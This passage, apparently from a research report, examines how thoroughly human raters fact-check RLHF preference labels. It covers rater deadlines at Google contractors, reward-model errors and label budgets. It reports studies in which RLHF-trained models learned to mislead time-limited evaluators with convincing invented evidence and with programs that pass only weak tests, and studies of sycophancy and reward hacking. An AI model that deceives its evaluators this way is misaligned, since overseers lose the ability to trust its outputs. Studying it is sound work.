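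A quick search can mislead someone checking a chatbot's answer even when good sources exist. A rater who searches for "Britain Suez 1882" will find pages about the British occupation of Egypt that year, and may think they confirm that Britain bought the canal shares in 1882. Searching for the purchase without the year, or reading one of the pages properly, would probably reveal the correct date. An isolated error like this is less dangerous than a popular myth, because many websites repeat the myth. The experiments compared searching with not searching, so they don't show how much a more careful search would have helped.

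*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) found that research made raters' judgements better and less partisan. In the experiment, liberal and conservative raters judged 374 news-like articles. Some did no research, some had to search and submit a link to the best evidence they found, and others reviewed evidence without searching for it. According to the University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), a large panel of raters who had each searched independently would judge articles better than a small panel of journalists.

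Requiring raters to submit a link may explain some of the difference, since they have to choose between sources instead of glancing at the first few results. A large panel also cancels out some individual mistakes. But the two sets of results could agree even without these differences in method, because Aslett and colleagues' main finding concerns only false articles. They also found that searching could increase belief in true articles, especially those from low-quality sources.

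Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true, and searching raises raters' acceptance of every claim by seven percentage points, from 80% to 87% for true claims and from 32% to 39% for false ones. Label accuracy would rise from 79% to 84%, even though raters would also accept more false claims. Searching would not help a rater choose between two answers, because it would make both more believable.

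## Whether rater mistakes carry over into trained models

Better-checked labels help users only if they change what the chatbot writes. A single wrong label may have almost no effect, because a reward model learns from many thousands of labels. But a mistake that many raters share can affect the chatbot more than it affected the labels, because the last stage of training favours whatever the reward model scores highly.

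### From labels to answers

A reward model adjusts its scores to fit patterns that recur across many pairs. If raters' mistakes are scattered, nothing in the answers predicts them, and they mostly weaken the signal, as the formula for random flips showed. But if raters regularly choose answers with exact dates over vaguer ones, whether or not the dates are right, the reward model learns to score exact dates highly, including in answers no rater has seen.

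Optimisation can make the problem worse. In its simplest form, best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers about the Suez Canal contain an impressive but wrong date, and the reward model scores those answers above all the others. With 16 answers to choose from, the error rate rises from 10% to 81%, because that is how often at least one answer has the wrong date. If the reward model scored those answers below the others, the same selection would almost eliminate the error. RLHF also favours answers that the reward model scores highly, but it does so by changing the chatbot itself instead of choosing among finished answers.

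*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how raters' bias towards answers that agree with the user carries over into trained models. If raters favour such answers on average, the reward model scores them more highly and optimisation makes them more common. The same reasoning should apply to anything else that raters regularly overvalue, such as a wrong date stated confidently.

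*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that working conditions which shift many raters' judgements in the same direction could eventually shift the chatbot's behaviour too. This is plausible but has not been measured. In support, the paper cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can lower an AI model's true performance.

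Even perfect labels may not produce an accurate chatbot. The reward model described earlier receives only a prompt and an answer, with no sources. If it has no information about when Britain bought the canal shares, a correct label on the Suez pair can't teach it to recognise other wrong dates. It might instead learn to score answers with fewer dates higher.

### An experiment with time-limited raters

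Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Participants judged single answers as right or wrong rather than comparing pairs.

In one task, a model answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words) and wrote an argument for each choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct option. In the other task, a model wrote a program, which was correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests, 34 on average.

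The researchers trained small open models with three rewards. Two were reward models for the questions, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried rater instead. People in a pilot study had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

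The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 items and had evaluators judge the model's output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated the false acceptance rate only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

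| Task and training reward | False acceptance rate, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% | 14.3 points |

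The models' true accuracy barely improved, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. Evaluators also put in no less effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

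Comments from the evaluators suggest why they did worse. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The model-written programs became harder to read and better at passing evaluators' simple tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed nearly three-quarters of the tests in the dataset.

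Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their experiment doesn't show the effect of longer checking. Reading a whole passage takes about 15 minutes at a normal pace, so an evaluator with three minutes could read only about a fifth of it. More time should help evaluators catch invented quotations, which they can look for in the passage. It may help less when the model takes a real quotation out of context.

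A smaller experiment suggests what accurate labels might do. The researchers retrained the models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the items. Accuracy rose, and the false acceptance rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards, which supports the idea that flawed rewards had taught the models to mislead people. But the question-answering model's arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, probably because the reward depended only on which option the model chose.

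### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report finding major bugs in this experiment while trying to build on its code. They describe the bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR 2026 blog track.

The most serious problem is that neither reward model for the questions was given the passage, although the evaluators in the human study were. Each reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

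The code also cut the passage off after fewer than 500 tokens, so the model received very little of it during training. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

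The programming task had similar but milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

The critics then corrected one of the three setups, in which the reward model was trained on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. (In the post's appendix, the rise is from 36% to 70%.) The critics found no support for the original claim in this setup.

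They had changed several things at once, so they also restored the missing-passage faults while keeping the newer model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original decline, although the critics blame it entirely in their summary. The older model or the lack of a reasoning step must also have contributed.

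According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because people who evaluate answers also work with limited information. Wen added that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this choice and that the earlier judges had other sources of information.

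The reply has some merit. A reward model without the passage is like a rater who judges an answer only by reading it, so the experiment may show what happens when training rewards answers that nobody has checked. But that makes it a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, where a reward model may have learned some of the relevant facts in earlier training. The experiment also shows how careful labelling can be wasted, because one reward model was trained on the verdicts of judges who had no time limit but had no access to the evidence behind those verdicts.

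The critics did not repeat the human study or correct the other two setups, so nobody knows what the false acceptance rates would be with sound training. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that products trained on user feedback have already shown misleading behaviour. They question how often this happens when paid raters provide the labels.

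### Errors that researchers add on purpose

A simpler way to study label errors is to add them to a dataset, train a reward model and see what changes. Researchers usually add the errors by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, trained two small reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and fell to chance with 50%.

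Accuracy didn't reflect all the harm from swapped labels. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 11% of the test pairs, and with 30% swapped, it changed on 20%. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, compared with about 33% for the larger model. Random swaps should shrink this gap without changing which answer scores higher, but the smaller model also came to rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped.

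Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers. The more labels he had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers, and with 50% swapped it did no better than picking at random. Yet each corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

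It also mattered which pairs were mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs whose answers had the closest scores, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when he swapped half of all labels at random. When he swapped the 30% with the widest gaps, it changed on only 23%. If raters mostly make mistakes on close pairs, experiments with random swaps underestimate the harm. But factual errors don't always occur in close pairs. For example, a rater fooled by smooth prose may think Answer A about the Suez Canal is clearly better.

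*Beyond Binary Preferences* found that reward models can tolerate many random errors. The average benchmark score was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were random and 53.2% when all of them were. Randomizing half of the labels is milder than swapping half of them, because about three-quarters of the labels remain correct.

These results come from HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness rather than fact-checking. Wu measures accuracy as agreement with the dataset's original labels, some of which are wrong.

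### Errors that raters really make

Experiments with artificial errors can't show what would happen if raters checked more carefully. A direct test would train two chatbots on the same response pairs, one with quick labels and one with thoroughly checked labels, and compare the accuracy of their answers. No published study seems to have done this with human raters.

The raters in the study by Findeis and colleagues chose the less accurate answer about 23% of the time when they didn't call a tie. That rate alone isn't enough to predict the effect on a reward model, which would also depend on whether the mistakes were random or shared.

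*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives some evidence about errors already in public datasets. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the training data did not improve the starting reward model, but adding filtered pairs did. The researchers then reversed the labels on pairs that the filtering had discarded and trained on those too. For the largest reward model, the average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and the factuality score on one benchmark rose from 84.6 to 87.9. Reversing the discarded labels should have made the model worse if most of them had been right.

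The gain can't be credited to human fact-checking, though, because AI models had produced many of the original labels and did most of the filtering. Human filtering did seem to help in a smaller comparison, where it raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by AI alone. But the people were improving the labels in general, not just correcting factual errors.

The value of human labels may also depend on the model that learns from them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared reward models trained on production-grade human labels with others trained without any. When thousands of human labels were available, training without them worked slightly better for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Good human labels can therefore still help a strong model, but the comparison doesn't show whether fact-checking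 made them useful.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose their mistakes. In another experiment, Wu had 50 online raters choose between two answers and then justify their choice. On some trials, the page showed the rejected answer as if the rater had picked it, and raters failed to object 91% of the time. One rater had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the rater praised its "specific and accurate information". The experiment shows how easily people can defend a false answer they haven't checked. It doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work.

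Developers could collect many quick labels and use a few careful ones to correct them. This is difficult when some pairs are much easier to misjudge than others. *CleanRM* (October 2026) describes this case as an open problem and notes that many existing methods rely on rules of thumb or can't guarantee that the corrected reward model will be accurate.

### Training on pairs chosen for accuracy

Researchers have also built preference pairs specifically to make models more accurate. Automatic fact-checkers usually supply the labels, so this work suggests what factual labels can achieve, but not how long raters would need to produce them. Much of it uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model.

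An early example, by Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME* (2024), began with a small experiment on biographies. An automatic checker measured the share of claims that were correct. Llama 2, an open model that is now obsolete, scored 39.1% before the extra training and 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents. The researchers first taught it to write biographies and then trained it with DPO on two kinds of pairs:

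| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Correct claims before DPO | Correct claims after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own more accurate answers | Its own less accurate answers | 37.9% | 41.6% |
| Answers written with retrieved documents | The model's own answers | 35.7% | 23.5% |

Training on the second kind of pair raised the number of false claims from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography, although the preferred answers were more accurate on average. Lin and colleagues think the preferred answers contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to make detailed claims without the knowledge to support them. Rewarding a chatbot for giving the correct year of the share sale could likewise teach it to supply exact years when it doesn't know them. Other differences between retrieved and unassisted answers may also have contributed to the increase in false claims.

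The researchers then tried a wider range of prompts with a larger version of Llama 2. Ordinary preference training tended to favour longer, more detailed answers with more false claims. The revised method used the model's own answers as examples for factual prompts and added preference pairs based on accuracy. The resulting model scored 5.6 points higher on the biography test than the one with ordinary training and was about as helpful. The method changed both the example answers and the preference pairs, so the preference pairs may account for only part of the gain.

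*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that more accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. A model trained to prefer them may simply learn to write much less. To prevent this, the researchers chose pairs of answers that differed clearly in accuracy but were within about 10% of each other in length.

Another approach is to correct existing preference labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses an automatic checker to mark each answer as factual or not, and reverses the label whenever raters preferred a false answer to a factual one. In the Suez example, this would switch the preference from Answer A to Answer B. The correction depends on the checker's accuracy, since marking a true answer as false could reverse a correct label.

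Using several checkers can reduce that risk. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) keeps a pair only if all the automatic measures rank the same summary higher. This removes many doubtful labels but, like a panel of raters, can't remove an error that all the checkers share.

The checker also needs the right evidence. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tests whether the rejected answer in each pair is wrong, since a pair of equally accurate answers can teach a model only about style or other differences. One version of the test compares the two answers, and another checks the rejected answer against a source document, which can catch errors in details that the preferred answer leaves out. In the Suez pair, Answer B doesn't give a year for the share sale, so comparing the answers would not reveal that 1882 is wrong, but checking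 a history of the canal would.

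## What is known about checking in working rating operations

It is harder to find out how much checking goes into the labels developers buy than to test how much checking could help. Developers publish little about daily rating work, and contractors often employ the raters. The available evidence consists of written instructions, figures on raters' speed and output, and workers' accounts to reporters. Instructions show what a developer asked for but not what raters did. Workers can describe the job firsthand, but those who contact reporters may be less happy with it than their colleagues.

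### Instructions that limit checking

In two well-documented projects from 2022 that used raters to label training data, OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, and Anthropic did not expect its raters to check many facts.

Google's 2023 instructions for its chatbot work were more explicit about how much checking to do. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described documents that contract workers had shared with Bloomberg. Raters had to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, using their "current knowledge or quick web search". The guidelines for judging helpfulness included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". These instructions put raters on the second or third rung of the ladder of checking depth.

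In another example from the guidelines, a chatbot answering the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed this as a minor mistake for that question. By the same reasoning, a rater could notice the wrong year in the Suez pair and still choose Answer A for its style. Giving the rater more time to check would not change that label, though changing the instructions might.

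This tolerance is easier to defend for film dates than for medical advice. Another example in the same instructions covered what evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Workers without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws.

### Deadlines and guesses

The documents Alba described included deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, a summary of a 2023 Insider report, gives a range of 60 seconds to several minutes per task. Raters saw a prompt and two chatbot answers and picked the better one, so the Insider report is directly about preference labels. Some said they lacked the time to research which answer was better, especially on technical subjects, and ended up guessing. One described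 the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

A 60-second limit can be too short even to read the answers. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs 72 seconds to read two 150-word answers, before looking anything up. But the shortest limits may have applied to short answers or to tasks that didn't involve facts. The reports don't show how common each limit was or how often raters exceeded it.

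Workers and Google also disagreed about how strictly the deadlines were enforced. Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the contractor Appen, told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for reviewing its employees' performance. Appen did not respond to requests for comment. Stackhouse had warned the US Congress in a May 2023 letter that the pace of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

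The rest of Bloomberg's evidence came mainly from unnamed contractors, including six then working for Google. Some of Appen's workers were also in a dispute with the company, which had dismissed six of them and later reinstated them. These workers had reasons to criticise the work, and Google had reasons to defend it. The written guidelines and deadlines are stronger evidence than either side's description because they exist independently of the workers' complaints.

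Raters couldn't easily resolve doubts about a task. Their only direct contact with Google was a comments box on each item, and they didn't know where the answers came from or how Google would use their ratings. A rater who was unsure whether a wrong date mattered had to decide alone, and colleagues with the same question could decide differently.

Similar complaints appeared in 2025. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report about raters at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor. One woman, who joined in spring 2024, used the guidelines to choose between two answers and rate each for violations. She said that raters typically received as little information as possible, or that the guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which covers the same report, describes a rater who felt pressured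 to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

### Raters outside their expertise

A rater can avoid guessing by skipping a difficult item. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report on a change to GlobalLogic's rules. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or maths. The new rule was, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip an item if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

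One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping was to pass the task to someone better qualified. Whether skipping did this depends on what happened to the skipped items. Suppose 20 of every 100 prompts fall outside a rater's expertise, and the rater's label accuracy is 80% on familiar prompts and 55% on unfamiliar ones. If the rater labels everything, overall accuracy is 75%. If the rater skips the 20 unfamiliar prompts and specialists label them with 80% accuracy, overall accuracy rises to 80%. If nobody labels the skipped prompts, accuracy on the labeled ones is also 80%, so the accuracy figure doesn't reveal that the dataset has lost its hardest subjects.

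Google's requirement to add a note could be useful if the note stays with the label. Developers could then give the label less weight, send the pair to a specialist or use only the rater's opinion of the format. Later users who receive only the choice between A and B can't tell a layperson's guess about a drug interaction from a pharmacist's judgment.

### What Google says the ratings are for

Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on content, style, format and other factors. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new skipping rule need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters only had to judge the parts they understood. In 2023, Google told Bloomberg that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead.

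These points weaken the argument that hurried raters lead to an inaccurate chatbot. A person can tell whether an answer is badly laid out without medical training or three hours of work. This defence is weaker when the rater gives one overall preference, as in the tasks that Insider described, because a single choice doesn't show whether the rater preferred the facts or the layout.

Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that the ratings were feedback "to improve these models" but did not directly affect the models' output. It is unclear what Google means by "directly", since even a label used for RLHF affects the chatbot only through the reward model. In its later statements, Google emphasised measurement. It may use different ratings for different purposes, and it does not specify in these statements which ones, if any, train a reward model.

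Rating errors can matter even if Google uses the ratings only to measure the chatbot's performance, not to train it. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, a new version that makes more confident mistakes may look like an improvement, and the ratings would then influence which version reaches the public. Google says it also has other ways to measure and improve accuracy, which could catch that misjudgment.

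### Slower procedures

Some research projects describe a more deliberate process. For *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) collected preferences between chatbot answers in Chinese from 29 professional raters with university degrees, who could use any tools they needed to check facts. Each rater completed about 40 three-answer comparisons in eight hours of active work, or about 12 minutes per comparison.

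Much of the twelve minutes would go on work other than fact-checking. The answers in the project's test set averaged roughly 440 Chinese characters, so reading three of them would take around five minutes. Raters also had to score each answer, mark faulty passages and rank the answers. They were allowed but not required to check facts, and the daily average doesn't show how long they spent searching.

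The table compares this pace with the other figures. The Google figures are limits or deadlines, while the two research projects reported how long the work took.

| Operation | Source of the figure | Time per task | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google contractors comparing two answers | Report based on workers' accounts | From 60 seconds | From 30 seconds |
| Google contractors auditing answers | Internal documents | From 3 minutes | 3 minutes, if the task had one answer |
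| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, two answers | Researchers' stated range | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | 5 seconds to 2.5 minutes |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues, three answers | Average daily output | About 12 minutes | About 4 minutes |

The Chinese project relied on repetition and review as well as time. The researchers arranged the five answers to each prompt into five overlapping groups of three. Two people independently labelled each item and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed differences by referring to the written guidelines, and passed serious disputes to other teams and finally to the developers. If two people judged every group of three, each answer was read six times, for about 24 minutes in total. At about four minutes per reading, raters may still miss an error that takes ten minutes to find.

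The researchers assigned prompts according to raters' expertise and past performance, whereas GlobalLogic's raters had to attempt subjects they did not know. One review team then checked 30% of the labels, and another independently checked 30%. If each team sampled at random from all the labels, about half of the labels went through neither check. Reviewers could see the original labels, so the researchers slipped in items with agreed answers to discourage them from simply approving those labels.

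Even so, raters' judgements often conflicted. One rater might prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, which makes a consistent ranking impossible. About 20% of the human judgements on one half of the test set and 22% on the other were inconsistent with the final rankings. The figures for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were 26% and 32%. The researchers resolved each conflict by treating the answers involved as equally good. This is sensible when raters' tastes differ, but it can discard a careful rater's work. If one person ranks an answer lower after finding a false date, and others rank it higher for its style, the answers can end up tied even though one is more accurate.

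In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an AI model verified objective pairs in advance and marked each response as correct or incorrect. Raters still read the responses but no longer had to consult a model, which saved a lot of time. Fact-checking tasks required a web search, but a rater who labeled a pair in ten seconds can't have searched much. Some quick labels may have been for pairs that needed no research, and others may have relied heavily on the AI's verdict. In the Google DeepMind experiment, raters often followed incorrect AI verdicts, so these labels may be less independent of the AI than the term "human label" suggests.

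The researchers also gave priority to objective pairs on which people were unlikely to disagree, and discarded pairs when a rater could not decide. This avoids spending time on pairs with no clear answer, but it also makes the labels look more reliable than labels for unselected pairs would. AI models decided which pairs counted as objective, and people who reviewed 500 of those decisions agreed with 87.4% of them.

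Another approach is to remove inaccurate answers before anyone compares them. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preferences between long research reports written by AI systems. Human reviewers and an AI checker first discarded reports with evident factual errors, disorganised citations or weak reasoning, and kept the two best for each of more than 5,000 questions. At least three people from a pool of 16, all with a master's degree or higher, then chose the report they preferred overall, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and how well it met the user's needs.

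When the two jobs are separate, raters do not have to search for obvious mistakes while weighing everything else. But subtle mistakes can get past the filter, and raters may then prefer a report that contains one. The filter also removes pairs in which one report is plainly wrong and the other is right. A reward model trained only on the remaining pairs would have few examples from which to learn that a serious factual error should outweigh good writing.

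### Records missing from preference datasets

Someone who downloads a preference dataset usually can't tell which of these procedures produced a label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* lists what outside researchers typically receive: the prompt, the answers, the label and often the time of the judgement. Codes that identify individual raters are not always available. Datasets usually omit how long raters worked on each task, their workload, their breaks and the material they had seen earlier. Task assignment logs are often missing too.

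The paper is about whether distress alters raters' judgements, so its list leaves out some of what an outsider would need to study fact-checking, such as what raters looked up and what they declined to judge.

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Active time on each item, and the time limit | Whether raters had time to check, and whether they used it |
| Search queries | Which claims raters investigated, and whether they checked both answers equally |
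| Pages opened and the passage relied on | Whether the evidence was sound and the rater understood it |
| Skipped items and where they went next | Whether difficult subjects reached a specialist or disappeared from the data |
| A stable code for each rater, with employer and expertise | Whether certain people or teams make the same mistakes |
| The version of the instructions in force | Whether a change in the labels came from a change in the rules |

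Each record alone is weak evidence of checking. A rater could have spent the time between two labels searching or taking a break. A search query shows that someone looked for evidence but not that they read it. A source link is more informative when the rater also saves the relevant passage, as the raters in the Japanese fact-checking project did. Together, the records would let a researcher distinguish a rater who checked a claim and misread the source from one who never checked it.

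Rater codes matter because shared working conditions can make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates this with a standard formula from survey research. If raters work in groups of $n$ and the correlation between judgements within a group is $\rho$, the number of labels must be divided by

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

to estimate how many independent labels they are worth. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 20.9, so single labels from 1,000 raters carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation is an assumption, because nobody has measured it among raters who produce preference labels. But a contractor that gives everyone the same three-minute deadline and the same advice about minor errors could plausibly create one.

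Collecting more labels would not remove a bias caused by raters' working conditions. In another of the paper's examples, 20% of labels come from raters whose conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, which raises the overall preference for that kind of answer by 3 points. Developers could also miss the problem when they test the reward model, because they often use labels from the same group of raters. A reward model that had learned those raters' mistakes would match their labels and look accurate.

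Publishing raters' search histories can reveal private information, and raters may work differently if they know their employer logs every page they open. Developers could replace names with random codes, release only the searches made during a task, or let an auditor inspect the full logs privately.

### Why the accounts cannot measure the effect of checking

Press reports of raters guessing do not show how many labels were wrong, because a guess can be correct and the reports contain no reference labels to check the raters' labels against.

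Comparing Google's contractors with the slower projects wouldn't answer the question either. The Chinese project's raters had more time, but they also had different prompts, a way to resolve disputes and several layers of review. If their labels were more accurate, any of these differences could be the reason.

The slower projects report some comparisons, but none isolates the effect of fact-checking. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained one reward model on about 38,000 comparisons labelled by humans and another on about 332,000 labelled by GPT-4o. The model trained on human labels scored 64.7% on the project's own test, and the other scored 54.9%. That test favoured the human labels because the researchers had used the same labelling procedure to create it. On RewardBench, an existing English-language test, the scores were 89.7% and 82.2%. These results suggest that the human labels were valuable,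 but they don't show how much of that value came from looking up facts.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers relabelled pairs from their human-verified set in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels. On objective pairs, people without AI tools matched 81% of the labels, and a combination of AI models and human guidance matched 87%. On subjective pairs, the figures were 76% and 77%. The larger difference on objective pairs would be expected if the tools helped to verify facts. But the original raters had used AI tools too, so some of the extra agreement may reflect mistakes that the tools repeated. The methods also differed in who or what made the judgement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

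Rule changes in working operations could still produce better evidence. When GlobalLogic stopped letting raters skip unfamiliar subjects, it made a before-and-after comparison possible. Someone with the internal records could take similar specialist prompts from both periods, ask experts to label them without knowing the date, and see whether the original raters' accuracy changed. New chatbot versions or new staff could distort the result, so it would be more reliable to introduce the rule for randomly chosen raters first. A developer could test time limits in the same way.

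## How to spend a fixed number of rater hours

A developer with 100 hours of rating time can have raters label more pairs, assign several raters to each pair, or give each rater longer to check. Thorough checking makes each label far more expensive. Preference labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The three professional raters who labelled the claims in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* together cost about $7.50 per claim. At that rate, verifying a ten-claim answer would cost $75, enough to buy more than 100 preference labels.

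### More raters per item

Extra raters help most when they make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two are. If each is right with probability $p=0.75$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.844$$

With five raters, the figure is 89.6%. The first two extra raters add 9.4 percentage points and the next two add only 5.3.

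These gains are smaller when raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 35% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer sounds better. Each rater is still right 75% of the time on average, but a majority of three is right only 80.8% of the time and a majority of five 82.6%. Accuracy peaks at about 83% with seven raters, then falls towards 80% because a very large panel gets nearly every misleading item wrong.

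The majority labels that Jain and colleagues measured for single sentences fit this second calculation better than the first. The last column shows what three or five raters would achieve if their mistakes were independent.

| Ratings | One rater | Measured majority | Majority with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, about five per sentence | 75.1% | 80.6% or 84.7% | About 90% |
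| Follow-up with quotations, hard sentences only | 75.1% | 84.5% | About 90% |
| Later wave, between three and four per sentence | 82.7% | 85.8% | About 92% |

Majority voting produced between one-third and two-thirds of the gain it would have if raters' mistakes had been independent. Five ratings at the first wave's pace took about 12 minutes per sentence, while a single rating in the later wave took about 4.6 minutes and was roughly as accurate as the first wave's majority vote. The later raters had more practice, so the extra time they spent on each rating may not fully explain their accuracy.

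### More items

A developer can have three raters check the same pair or have each rater check a different one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested a similar choice with emotion labels, where the goal was to predict how a panel of raters would label each item. A second extra label on the same item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first extra label. In simulations with a fixed budget, spreading labels across more items did better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 settings, and significantly better in 14. But raters can't look up the right answer to a question about emotions, so the result may not apply to factual errors.

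Whether more labels can make up for lower accuracy depends on how much information each label carries. Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it (see the earlier formula for random flips). If careful raters only slightly prefer one answer, and ordinary raters' labels match the careful choice with probability $p$, the margin between the answers is multiplied by $2p-1$. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it, so the information in each label is roughly proportional to $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a coin flip.

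Raters in the first wave made 25.2 ratings an hour with 75.1% accuracy, which gives about 6.4 units of information per rater-hour. Raters in the later wave made 13.0 ratings an hour with 82.7% accuracy, which gives about 5.6 units. By this measure, the faster work produced more information, and the slower raters would have needed about 85% accuracy to match it. Differences in practice and AI help between the two waves confound the comparison, which also assumes that raters are as accurate on preference labels as on single sentences.

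By the same formula, labelling more pairs is better than having more raters label each pair. Three labels with 75% accuracy are worth 0.75 units if they are on three different pairs, but a majority label from three independent raters with that accuracy on one pair is worth 0.47. This doesn't apply to a test set, where each item needs the right label.

These results may not hold when mistakes are systematic. The formula gives labels that are 40% accurate the same value as labels that are 60% accurate, even though labels that are 40% accurate are wrong more often than right.

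### Deeper checks

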